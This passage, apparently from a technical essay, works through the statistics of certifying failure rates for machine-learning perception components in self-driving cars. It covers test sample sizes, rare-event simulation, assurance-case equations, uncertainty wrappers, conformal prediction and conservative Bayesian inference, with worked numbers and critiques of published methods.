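These sample sizes apply only to independent examples. Salako and Zhao use a simple model of dependent tests, in which each failure is followed by another with probability r. The chance of passing n tests without a failure is then roughly e^(−n(1−r)p). If r is 0.9, the team needs ten times as many tests. If every test has the same result as the one before it, a million passes provide no more evidence than one.

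Twelve images of one approach come close to that extreme when fog or a parked truck causes the misses. Pai's 26,393 images would fill about 2,200 approaches. If the component confirmed the sign on all of them, the team could claim at 95% confidence only that it overlooks fewer than 14 signs in 10,000, which is seven times the limit. If the team instead takes one image from each approach to keep the images independent, it needs 26,393 approaches, more than the 15,000 it would need to test the limit per sign directly.

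Labels also have to be more accurate as the limit gets stricter. If one label in a thousand is wrong, three million examples contain 3,000 wrong labels. Most will look like errors by the model, and someone has to check each one. A wrong label is dangerous when the model makes the same mistake, because the test then records a pass.

### A 2026 proposal to certify one in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for neural networks based on this kind of statistics. A regulator would set the acceptable failure probability, and the developer would verify that the network meets it without examining the network's internals. The main example is an automatic emergency braking system with a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

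The verification uses an existing method called RoMA. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image, for instance with added glare, and records the network's highest confidence score for a wrong answer on each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a copy would cause an error. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many images and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average.

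Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence in advance, but they don't give the number. It is

4.6 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

even if every image gives a perfect result. A computer that processed a million images a second would need 73,000 years. A plain pass-or-fail test with no errors would need 4.6 billion different images, which the same computer could process in 77 minutes if anyone could collect them.

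Fitting a curve can give a probability of 10⁻⁹ after only a few thousand altered copies. But an event that rare lies six standard deviations from the average, and a thousand samples seldom contain anything much beyond three, so the check for normality can't confirm the curve's shape that far out. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which RoMA came within 1% of exact results on small collision-avoidance networks. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but 1% is ten million times 10⁻⁹.

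The proposal also mixes units, setting its limit per hour but measuring errors per altered image. At ten images a second, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per image amounts to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors an hour. Because the method starts only from images the network classifies correctly, it leaves out pedestrians the network misses in unaltered images.

Levy and Perl's plan for dividing the limit among conditions is more promising. If glare affects one hour in a hundred, the network may fail a hundred times as often in glare for the same overall risk. The plan can't help with conditions that are always present, though, and they treat sensor noise as one of these. The braking example is an illustration, and they name a trial on a real deployed system as future work. Their bound would require about 23,000 images for a limit of one in a hundred, so the method may be useful for modest claims about how a network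 copes with disturbances.

### Simulating rare events

Most hours of driving contain nothing dangerous, so most of the three billion hours would be wasted. Rare-event simulation saves time by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and then correcting for their higher frequency. The standard technique is importance sampling, which weights each failure in situation x by P(x) ÷ Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of x in use and Q(x) is its probability in the simulation.

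Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one drive in 100,000, and the car fails to stop in 1% of these cases. The failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per drive, and ordinary simulation would need about 100 million drives to produce ten failures. If the simulator instead makes a pedestrian step out on half of all drives, each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 2,000 drives then produce ten failures, and the estimate is

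10 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 2,000 = 10⁻⁷.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations around the car under test, using only the moments that mattered for safety. They reported that this made the evaluation between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster. If such a gain carried over to a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it would cut the required testing from three billion hours to between 30,000 and three million.

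The gain depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. In the example, the other thousand drives have no pedestrian stepping out, and each carries a weight of about 2. A single failure among them would raise the estimate from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻³. If none occurs, they rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000 for ordinary driving. The figure of 10⁻⁷ therefore covers only pedestrians behind vans, and the safety case needs other evidence that the car doesn't fail in ordinary driving. Learned components make this harder because they can fail on scenes that look easy to a person.

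Errors in the simulator carry over into the estimated failure rate. If pedestrians in reality step out on one drive in 50,000, and the camera system misses 3% of real pedestrians instead of 1%, the true failure rate is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per drive. Running more simulations would only make the team more certain of the wrong number. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan et al., 2023) partly addresses this by training simulated traffic on recorded vehicle paths and adjusting it until crashes and near misses occur about as often as on real roads. A perception model also needs realistic camera images, which realistic traffic doesn't provide.

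Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same shift when fast computers made very long simulated tests practical. The main source of doubt moved from the number of tests to the equipment that runs them and judges the results. If the judging program detects only half of all failures, a test with no recorded failures supports an upper limit on the failure probability twice as high as it would with perfect detection.

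A team can check the parts of a simulated estimate more easily than the whole, because checking the whole would mean observing an event that happens once in ten million drives. Road recordings show how often pedestrians step out from behind vans. Staged encounters with dummies on a test track can measure the miss rate, since 500 encounters should produce about 5 misses if the rate is 1% and about 15 if it is 3%.

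## Carrying test results over to operation

Kläs and colleagues ask what a team needs, besides a count of misses in a test, to support a claim about the road. In their example, a detector must miss fewer than 2 in 1,000 stop signs without giving a warning, at a confidence level of 99.99%. On a test of 100,000 stop sign images, it passes with fewer than 149 such misses. That result holds on the road only if the test images resemble those the cars will record, the labels are correct, the team did not use the images to develop the model, and the cars stay inside the operational design domain.

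### Conditions on the test data

Even a separate test set may not be new to the model if the team split the recorded images at random. A camera that takes ten images a second produces near-copies, so a random split can put one image of a sign into the training set and the next into the test set. Teams can avoid this by splitting the data by drive, or by road if several drives pass the same signs.

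A representative test set contains each kind of input as often as it occurs in use. Collected data is seldom representative by accident, because test drivers tend to work on weekdays near the office and engineers tend to keep the images they find interesting.

Wrong labels are hardest to notice when they hide a miss by the model. The team usually uses the labels to select images for a test of missed signs. If a labeller overlooks a sign half hidden by leaves, the image never enters the test, although the model is quite likely to fail on it. Auditing the rest of the collection is slow. If one image in a thousand contains a sign and labellers overlook one sign in a thousand, an auditor will find about one overlooked sign per million images. Checking the labels against a road authority's list of sign positions would be faster.

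Developers often respond to such problems by arguing that they have improved the data as far as is reasonably practicable, and then treat the remaining errors as negligible. Kläs and colleagues reject this, because in most projects making those errors negligible would cost far more than anyone considers reasonable. They want the calculation to account for the errors instead. They do this only for label errors, and leave biased and incomplete data to later work.

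### One bound from five estimates

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, write the whole calculation on one line. With shorter symbols it is

probability of an unsafe output ≤ m × (1 − o − w) + o × (1 − g) + e × (1 − o).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | Upper bound on the share of signs the model misses | Set by the test result | Test inside the domain |
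| w | Share of misses that come with a warning | 0.30 | Test inside the domain |
| o | Probability of use outside the domain | 0.0005 | Fleet data and expert judgement |
| g | Share of use outside the domain that the system detects | 0.495 | Usage data and expert judgement |
| e | Share of labels that are wrong | 0.001 | Comparison of several labellers |

The first term covers misses inside the domain that come without a warning. The second covers undetected use outside the domain, where Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails, because nobody can test it on a representative sample of everything outside. The third covers wrong labels, on the assumption that every one of them hides a miss. (The exact factor in the first term is (1 − o)(1 − w). The shorter form is slightly optimistic, but by less than one in a million here.)

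If m is 0.001, which takes fewer than 64 misses in the 100,000 images, then out of a million stop signs the equation allows for

- 700 misses inside the domain without a warning,
- 250 signs outside the domain, undetected,
- 1,000 misses hidden by wrong labels.

The total is 1,950, just under the limit of 2,000. More than half of it comes from the labels, so this team would gain more from relabelling its data than from improving the model.

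The next table shows how large m may be as the team takes more of the terms into account.

| What the calculation includes | Highest m for a limit of 0.002 |
|---|---|
| Test misses only | 0.0020 |
| Also use outside the domain | 0.0015 |
| Also warnings about doubtful outputs | 0.0021 |
| Also a position check that detects cars outside Germany | 0.0025 |
| Also wrong labels, as in the 2022 paper | 0.0015 |
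| Also wrong labels, as in the one-line equation | 0.0011 |

The last two rows differ because in the 2022 paper, but not in the one-line equation, the warnings also reduce the misses hidden by wrong labels. The one-line equation is easier to defend because a team measures w on the misses it knows about, which don't include those hidden by wrong labels.

The share of misses that the component warns about is also hard to measure. In the example, it warned about 85 of roughly 200 misses, or 42%, but at 99.99% confidence the team can claim only that it warns about at least 30%. A better model makes this harder because it produces fewer misses to measure. If it misses five signs in the whole test and warns about all five, the team can claim at 95% confidence only that it warns about at least 55% of misses.

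The stated confidence level covers less than it appears to. It applies to m and w separately, so both bounds hold together with at least 99.98% confidence. Experts supply much of o and g, and Kläs and colleagues ask them to be pessimistic enough to match the confidence level. That would mean being wrong only about once in 10,000 such judgements, which I doubt any panel of experts could show.

### Why a one-in-a-million test result may not matter

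Suppose a team has tested a detector on three million stop signs without a miss, and can claim a miss rate of at most one in a million. Its labels are perfect, but one sign in a thousand lies outside the operational design domain, and nothing detects this. The equation gives

10⁻⁶ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ ≈ 0.001001,

or 1,001 unsafe outputs per million signs. A thousand of them come from outside the domain. If the team had tested only 30,000 signs, it could have claimed a miss rate of one in 10,000, and the total would have been 0.0011. Testing a hundred times as many signs improved the bound by less than a tenth.

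A model may not fail every time it is used outside its domain. A detector tested in Germany would probably recognise most French stop signs. But even if it missed only one sign in a hundred outside the domain, those misses would add 10 per million, ten times the number from inside. To reduce them to one per million, the team would have to show that the model misses at most one sign in a thousand outside the domain, or that the system detects 99.9% of such use. The position check in the example detects 99% of the cars that leave Germany, but those cars account for only half of the use outside the domain, so the bound falls from about 1,000 per million to about 500.

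Redefining the domain doesn't remove the difficulty. A car seldom leaves a domain like "public streets in Germany", but the test data must represent every German street in all weather. The team can test "dry streets in daylight" more easily, but cars will leave that domain every evening and whenever it rains. A narrow domain works well only if the system can reliably detect when it has left the domain, and darkness is easier to detect than an unfamiliar kind of sign.

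### Estimating the operational profile

The equation does not account for a test set whose images come from inside the domain but in the wrong proportions. To correct for this, a team has to estimate the operational profile. It can divide operation into situations, such as clear days and foggy mornings, and use fleet recordings, weather records and maps to estimate how often each occurs. Pai's sum for the failure probability then runs over situations instead of single inputs, with a miss rate for each situation.

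Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of signs in clear air and 5% in fog, and the team believes that 1% of approaches take place in fog.

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0015

If 1% of approaches take place in fog, the detector's overall miss rate is about 0.0015, which meets the limit of 0.002. If the share is 3%, the rate is 0.0025 and the detector exceeds the limit. The error in the overall rate is the error in the share of fog (0.02) times the difference between the miss rates with and without fog (0.049). Misjudging how often it drizzles therefore has little effect on the result if the model performs about as well in drizzle as without it.

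If the 1% comes from 5 foggy approaches among 500 recorded ones, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, and at 2.3% the result exceeds the limit. The range should be wider still if all five foggy approaches took place on the same morning.

For strict targets, a team can limit the ratio between how often each situation occurs in use and how often it occurs in the test. If no situation is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most three times the one in the test. A claim of one in a million then becomes three in a million, which many projects could accept. But the limit has to hold for every kind of input, including those nobody thought to name. If one input in 10,000 in use is of a kind missing from the test, the ratio has no limit, and the test could miss up to 100 failures per million inputs.

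### Results by situation in the CUBICS study

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimate the probability of failure separately for each situation and combine the estimates according to how often each situation occurs. They divide the domain by conditions such as weather and time of day, count successes and failures in each combination, and update the counts as new data arrive. When the conditions are uncertain, they split each result between the possible combinations. For example, if a failure occurs when the estimated chance of rain is 80%, they add 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

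Each estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed results, so r successes in n trials give (r + 1) ÷ (n + 2). An accompanying uncertainty value, 2 ÷ (n + 2), falls as the number of trials grows. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the method recovered the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had built in. This was a fair check of the program, but the simulation satisfied every assumption of the method, so it did not test those assumptions.

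They then applied it to YOLOv12-Large, a widely used type of object detector, which they had trained on driving images from the BDD100K collection. They counted how many of the labelled people the detector found in the collection's 10,000 validation images.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
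| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The result in fog is not visible in the overall figure. Combining the estimates for each situation gives the same average, 0.653, because Herd and colleagues weight the situations by how often they occur in the same images, but the uncertainty value is 21 times higher. The separate estimates are more useful for a fleet whose conditions differ from those in the collection. For example, if a fleet encountered a tenth of people in fog at dawn and the rest on clear days, its expected share would be 0.61.

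Herd and colleagues recommend more testing in fog, or keeping the detector out of it. The data support a slightly stronger conclusion, that the detector probably has a weakness in fog. A standard binomial interval for 5 out of 22 runs from 8% to 45%, well below the result for clear days. But the 22 people in fog may come from only a few images, which would weaken this evidence.

They also tested the effect of the system getting the weather wrong, and concluded that this mostly blurs the differences between situations without making the estimates overconfident. But under their own formula, estimates for rare situations could become overconfident. If the system recorded a tenth of the people seen on clear days as seen in fog at dawn, the estimate for fog at dawn would rise from 0.25 to 0.63 and its uncertainty value would fall from 0.083 to about 0.004. Fog at dawn, the situation with the worst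 result, would then appear well tested and nearly as good as a clear day.

Dividing the domain more finely quickly leaves too little data for each situation. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, most of which have no examples. The detector encountered a truck on a foggy night only once and missed it, so the estimate of 0.33 depends more on the imaginary trials than on the real one. The method also counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as one right in front of the car, and it gives no weight to situations that nobody defined.

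### Changes after release

Even an accurate profile goes out of date. Kläs and colleagues let o, the probability of use outside the domain, rise with time, because signs get new designs and new kinds of buildings and vehicles appear on the streets. If o rose by 0.0005 a year, it would use up the limit of 0.002 after four years, even for a detector that never missed a sign inside its domain. A safety case that lets o rise therefore has an expiry date, which seems better than treating o as a constant that nobody revisits.

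Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in operation. Sometimes only the frequencies of conditions change, as when a fleet expands into a snowier region. The team can then recalculate the failure probability by weighting its test results by the new frequencies, provided it tested enough in snow. In other cases, the correct answer for the same image changes, for instance when a new law exempts buses from stop signs with a certain plate below them. Reweighting doesn't correct for that, so the team needs new labels.

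The model's output may not reveal either change, since it is still "sign" or "no sign", often with scores as high as before. Engineers can look for shift in quantities that need no labels, such as image brightness or how often the detector disagrees with the map. SafeML, a method mentioned by Kläs and colleagues, compares the statistics of recent inputs with those of earlier data. Such signals can appear quickly. For example, an increase in foggy approaches from 10 to 30 per 1,000 is hard to overlook.

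They show only that the inputs have changed, though, and the model may still perform well. Checking whether it misses more signs requires labelled data, and a lot of it if misses are rare. If the miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, then 3,000 labelled approaches will contain about three misses where the team would have expected 0.3. An estimate that pools all past data changes even more slowly. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so years of good results can hide a recent decline.

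### Uncertainty wrappers

The figures so far are averages over long periods of operation. A run-time confidence estimate applies to the current input, so a car can slow down when its detector is likely to be wrong. Most neural networks already give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, but nothing ensures that answers with a score of 0.99 are right 99% of the time.

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program around the model that estimates how likely the current answer is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how it handles three sources of error separately: the model's own imperfections, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope. Developers sort test images with a decision tree that splits them by conditions such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. For each resulting group, they calculate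 an upper bound on the model's error rate at a chosen confidence level. In operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports its bound. A second part of the wrapper checks whether the model is being used within its intended scope, for instance from the car's position.

If the model was wrong on 20 of 500 images taken in heavy rain at night, the upper bound on its error probability in those conditions is about 5.8% at 95% confidence. If there is also a 1% chance that the car has left its scope, and the developers assume the model is always wrong there, the overall bound is about 6.7%.

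The developers may then claim, with 95% confidence, that the model is wrong on at most 5.8% of inputs in this group. That is more specific than an average over all operation, but it is still an average over the group. If the tree doesn't split on snow covering signs, a snow-covered sign on a bright day will fall into the dry daylight group and be assigned that group's low error bound. The number of images in a group also limits how low its bound can be. A group of 5,000 images without an error supports a bound of 0.06%, and a bound of one in a million would require three million error-free images in that group.

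Decision trees also cause sudden jumps in the estimate, because a slight increase in rain can move an image into a group with a much higher one. The 2022 study looks for ways to make these changes more gradual.

### Confidence tied to the operational design domain

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) connect the confidence estimate to the hazard analysis. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. They trace the hazard to contributing conditions, such as poor light, fog and speed, and define measurable levels for each. Heavy rain, for example, means at least 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest of five fog levels means visibility below 60 metres.

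They then turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes before it. The network also includes how completely the training data cover the relevant scenarios, and how much the model's answers vary when the program randomly switches off parts of the model. While the car drives, sensors measure the weather, light and speed, and the network uses these measurements to calculate a confidence score.

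Engineers can trace such a score back to causes they understand, which is difficult with a neural network's own score. But experts supply the first version of the probability tables, so the score reflects their judgement until someone compares it with actual failures. A team would have to show, for example, that the detector works about 90% of the time when the score is 0.9. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the method in the driving simulator CARLA but report no such comparison.

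They also use decision trees to refine the limits of the domain from simulation data. As printed, one of the resulting rules puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another, with the other conditions the same, accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. Someone has to check rules like these before they are used in a car.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from its reference data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Developers can measure its false-alarm rate because they have plenty of data from inside the domain, but they can't measure its detection rate without a representative sample of inputs from outside, which they don't have. A detector that flags 95% of the images from some other collection might still miss most of the unfamiliar inputs it receives on the road.

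It therefore supports a statement of the form "the detector rejects at most 1% of normal inputs". Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors but consider it questionable to assign them a number in a safety argument, so g stays at zero for everything except simple checks like the car's position. This seems right to me, because setting g to 0.9 would cut the largest term of many safety cases tenfold based on a figure that nobody can verify.

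False alarms are also a problem. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of images raises six false alarms a minute, so designers usually have to combine several images before the car reacts. If one image in a thousand is outside the domain and this detector finds 90% of those, only about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the usual procedure, which works with any trained model. The following example applies it to a traffic-sign classifier with a probability of 90%.

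1. Collect 999 labelled images that the model has never seen.
2. For each image, subtract the model's score for the correct sign from 1. The result is high when the model is badly wrong.
3. Sort the 999 results and take the 900th, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For each new image, report every type of sign that the model gives a score of at least 0.3.

If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its result is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 positions among the sorted results. In 900 of these positions, it is no higher than the 900th result, so the reported set contains the right sign. This holds even for a poor model, but its sets are large, and a set such as "stop, give way or speed limit" gives the car little information.

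The same reasoning shows how many images a stricter guarantee needs. With 999 of them there are 1,000 positions, so the smallest error probability the procedure can promise, short of listing every sign, is one in a thousand. For one in a million, there must be a million positions. In general, for an error probability α and n calibration images,

(n + 1) × α ≥ 1, so n ≥ 1 ÷ α − 1 = 999,999.

With fewer than 999,999 images, the procedure has to report every possible sign each time, so the guarantee is true but useless. With exactly 999,999, the threshold is the worst result in the collection, and one wrongly labelled image could push it so high that nearly every set contains nearly every sign.

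The guarantee from a million images is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. The team has only one, and the threshold it gives may be too low. Angelopoulos and Bates show that with 1,000 images and a target of 90%, the true figure for a particular set usually lies between 88% and 92%. The variation is much more serious at a target of one in a million. With a million images, the same formula gives a 37% chance that the true error probability is above that target. To lower that chance to 5%, the team would have to set the threshold at the worst of about three million results, which is as many trials as a plain test without failures would need.

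Two papers from December 2025 address this weakness. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) questions whether guarantees from small calibration sets mean much in practice, with medical decisions in mind. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the one predictor that the team will use.

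An older variant also gives a guarantee for the single predictor, and engineers have misread it as a bound on a failure probability. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, find this mistake in three 2024 papers on control systems. In their counterexample, which uses two calibration runs, a system is unsafe in 30% of runs and the engineers want at most 20%. The predictor answers "safe or unsafe" if both calibration runs were unsafe, which happens 9% of the time, and "safe" otherwise. The theorem guarantees that, with a probability of at least 4%, the answer will cover at least 80% of new runs. This holds because "safe or unsafe" covers every run. But the engineers can't conclude with 4% confidence that the system is unsafe in at most 20% of runs, since the true figure is always 30%. Coppola and Mazo recommend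 ordinary binomial intervals for certifying safety, like the one used to set the limit of 149 misses.

### An average guarantee and the situation at hand

Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the prediction sets are always right for the first group and always wrong for the second, they are right 90% of the time overall, which meets a 90% guarantee. For a car, the second group could be every approach in fog. A driver in fog who was told that the system is right 90% of the time would be badly misled, because it would be wrong on every such approach.

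Angelopoulos and Bates point out that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the stated probability for every possible input. A team can calibrate separately for fog and clear air and get a guarantee for each, but each group needs its own images. For an error probability of one in a million, that means a million images in fog, and the guarantee still holds only on average over all kinds of fog.

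Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested several conformal methods on large image collections and found that performance fell sharply, below the guaranteed level, when the data shifted. The guarantee also failed for many individual classes when some classes were much rarer than others. In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) applied conformal prediction to leading models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and concluded that it did not provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses require.

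*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. The wrapper gave more reliable estimates of whether a single answer was wrong, which conformal prediction isn't designed to provide. For sets of answers, a combination of both methods adapted best to easy and hard inputs and came closest to the stated probability under different conditions. Kläs and Jöckel helped develop the wrapper, so an independent comparison would be welcome. The result is plausible, though, because the wrapper adds information about rain and darkness that a conformal threshold alone doesn't use.

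## Combining test results with other evidence

A team that relies only on testing needs three million failure-free hours to support a limit of one failure in a million hours at 95% confidence. Before the test starts, though, most teams have reviewed the component's design, measured earlier versions and perhaps proved that parts of it behave as intended. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test result, but an optimistic starting belief can make a short test look convincing.

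### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over every possible failure rate. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most one in ten million hours", but hardly anyone can defend a full distribution, which also gives the probability that the rate lies between two and three in a million hours. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the statement the engineer can defend. The result is the lowest confidence in the system that any prior consistent with that statement would give after the test.

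*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) restates the basic theorem from a 2019 study of autonomous vehicles by Xingyu Zhao and others. Suppose the engineer holds the 90% belief above, the target is one failure in a million hours, and the test produces no failures.

1. State the belief. The rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour with probability 0.9. The other 0.1 could lie anywhere above that.
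2. Find the least favourable prior. It puts the whole 0.9 at exactly 10⁻⁷, because no lower rate makes a failure-free test less likely. It puts the 0.1 just above 10⁻⁶, where the system misses the target but has the best chance of passing the test anyway.
3. Update. Multiply each probability by the chance of running T hours without a failure at that rate, and see what share of the total belongs to the good rate.

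| | Rate 10⁻⁷ | Rate just above 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the test | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of 830,000 hours without a failure | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Product | 0.828 | 0.044 |
| Belief after the test | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In general, if θ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, b is the target and c is the confidence the team wants, the test must last

T = ln[(c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (b − ε).

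Here that is ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (9 × 10⁻⁷), or about 830,000 hours, compared with three million without the prior.

Using prior evidence does reduce the testing needed, but the 830,000 hours of testing raised confidence only from 90% to 95%. The next table shows how much the result depends on the starting belief.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁶ |
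|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |
| 95% | None |

An engineer who is already 95% sure before testing that the error rate meets the target needs no test, so a reviewer should spend at least as much effort on the prior as on the test report. The test in the top row is longer than the test without a prior because the 95% here is the probability that the error rate meets the target, which an ordinary test doesn't provide.

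The method makes conservative assumptions only about what the engineer did not specify. If the engineer's 90% figure is too high, the result will be too optimistic, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

### What one failure does

If the component fails once during the test, the worst-case confidence in the target falls to zero, and no number of further failure-free hours can raise it. The engineer's 0.9 confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ allows for a rate of exactly zero, and the least favourable prior now puts the whole 0.9 there. A system with a rate of zero can't fail, so the failure rules this out and leaves only rates above the target, which had a prior probability of 0.1.

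To avoid this, the engineer also has to state a rate that the system certainly doesn't beat. Salako and Zhao use a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁵ fatal accidents per mile in their vehicle example. The same reasoning gives these test lengths for the example above.

| Lowest rate the engineer considers possible | Hours for 95% confidence after one failure |
|---|---|
| Zero | No test is long enough |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 21 million |
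| 10⁻⁹ | 7.7 million |

An ordinary test that allows one failure takes 4.7 million hours, so after a failure, using the prior makes the required test longer than that. A system that might be extremely good needs the longest test because a failure is more surprising the better the system is, and so counts more heavily against the belief that the system is good. A team can't avoid the longer test by dropping the prior once it has seen a failure, because it would then be choosing its method to suit the result.

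One failure causes a similar jump in the testing required for vehicles. Salako and Zhao take a target of 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per mile, about the rate for American drivers, and an engineering goal a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal, 75 million miles without a fatal accident would give 95% confidence that it meets the target. After one fatal accident, the same confidence would require 1.7 billion miles.

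Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to any number of failures and to priors that state probabilities for several ranges of failure probability. They calculate the lowest probability that the software will handle the next m demands correctly, rather than a bound on the failure probability. In one of their examples, the software must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. They compare two engineers, one who commits to a complete prior in which every failure probability is equally likely, and one who states only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges.

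| Failures seen | Demands needed, complete prior | Demands needed, three ranges only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 4 | 23,107 | 123,607 |

Both engineers assign the same probabilities to the three ranges. The complete prior cuts the first test to a tenth of its length only because of how it spreads belief within each range, which usually nobody can defend. The second failure and each one after it add about 24,000 demands to the testing the cautious engineer requires.

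Salako and Muhammad also find that a failure can make the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow. In this example, that happens unless the engineer had already given some probability to a range that excludes zero and ends below about 2 in 10,000.

In 1997, Littlewood and David Wright proposed a stricter rule for repairs than restarting the test. Under this rule, the team keeps both the failure and the earlier successes in its count and assumes that the repair changed nothing.

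### What could justify the prior

An engineer may believe that a simple conventional program has no faults. A reactor protection program can be small enough for people to read every line and prove much of it correct. Salako and Zhao use an example in which the assessor is 70% confident that such a program is fault-free.

The probability that a program is fault-free is most useful for predicting reliability over long periods of operation. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, an observer with no prior knowledge gives a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure only an even chance of surviving another thousand. If the observer is instead 90% sure beforehand that the program has no faults, and assumes nothing about how often it fails if it does have them, the worst-case chance of surviving another thousand hours is 97%. The chance of surviving a further billion hours is still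 at least 90%, because a program with no faults would never fail.

Is this route closed to a learned model? Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect the software of an autonomous vehicle to be fault-free, since it relies on imperfect machine learning. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, try to keep part of it open. They divide a network's error on new inputs into three parts:

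- the Bayes error, which even the best possible classifier would make, for example because careful people disagree about what an image shows;
- the approximation error, which comes from choosing a network design that can't represent the best classifier;
- the estimation error, which comes from training that didn't find the best network of that design.

Better engineering can reduce the last two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers should aim for a "possibly perfect" network, in which both are zero, and that an assessor might have some confidence that they have succeeded. The network's failure probability would then equal the Bayes error, and this would serve as the prior.

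I don't think this argument works for a perception model. The research cited to support it shows that training can find the best possible fit to the training data, but a network can fit its training images perfectly and still be wrong on many new ones, so a perfect fit doesn't make the estimation error zero. The Bayes error may also be too large. If one image in 10,000 is so ambiguous that even the best classifier gets it wrong half the time, the error rate can't fall below 5 in 100,000 images.

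Some learned models can be checked on every possible input. A small network that reads two sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 17 million possible inputs. If engineers can state the right answer for each, a computer can check them all in less than a minute. Doubt then remains only about the list of right answers and the equipment. The main obstacles for a perception model are the lack of a complete specification and the number of possible images, more than its having learned from data.

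A team with a perception model therefore needs a prior of the other kind, under which the failure rate is probably small. The obvious evidence for such a prior is the record of earlier models from the same process. If ten of them had all met a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 90% might be a fair prior probability that the eleventh meets it too. But it takes 30 million failure-free hours to show that one model meets this limit, so the ten would need 300 million in total, which only a large fleet could accumulate. The resulting prior would reduce the hours needed for the eleventh by about two million.

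Moderate targets are more promising. Three thousand signs without a miss support a limit of one in a thousand, and a company could well have such results for ten earlier models. Someone must still argue that the new model resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and a change of camera or network design may invalidate the comparison. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has yet established a quantitative link between most development activities and a network's error, and that expert judgement seems unavoidable.

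The evidence for the prior must also be separate from the test. A team that becomes 90% confident because of good results on recorded drives can't then use those drives as the test.

### Doubting that the tests are independent

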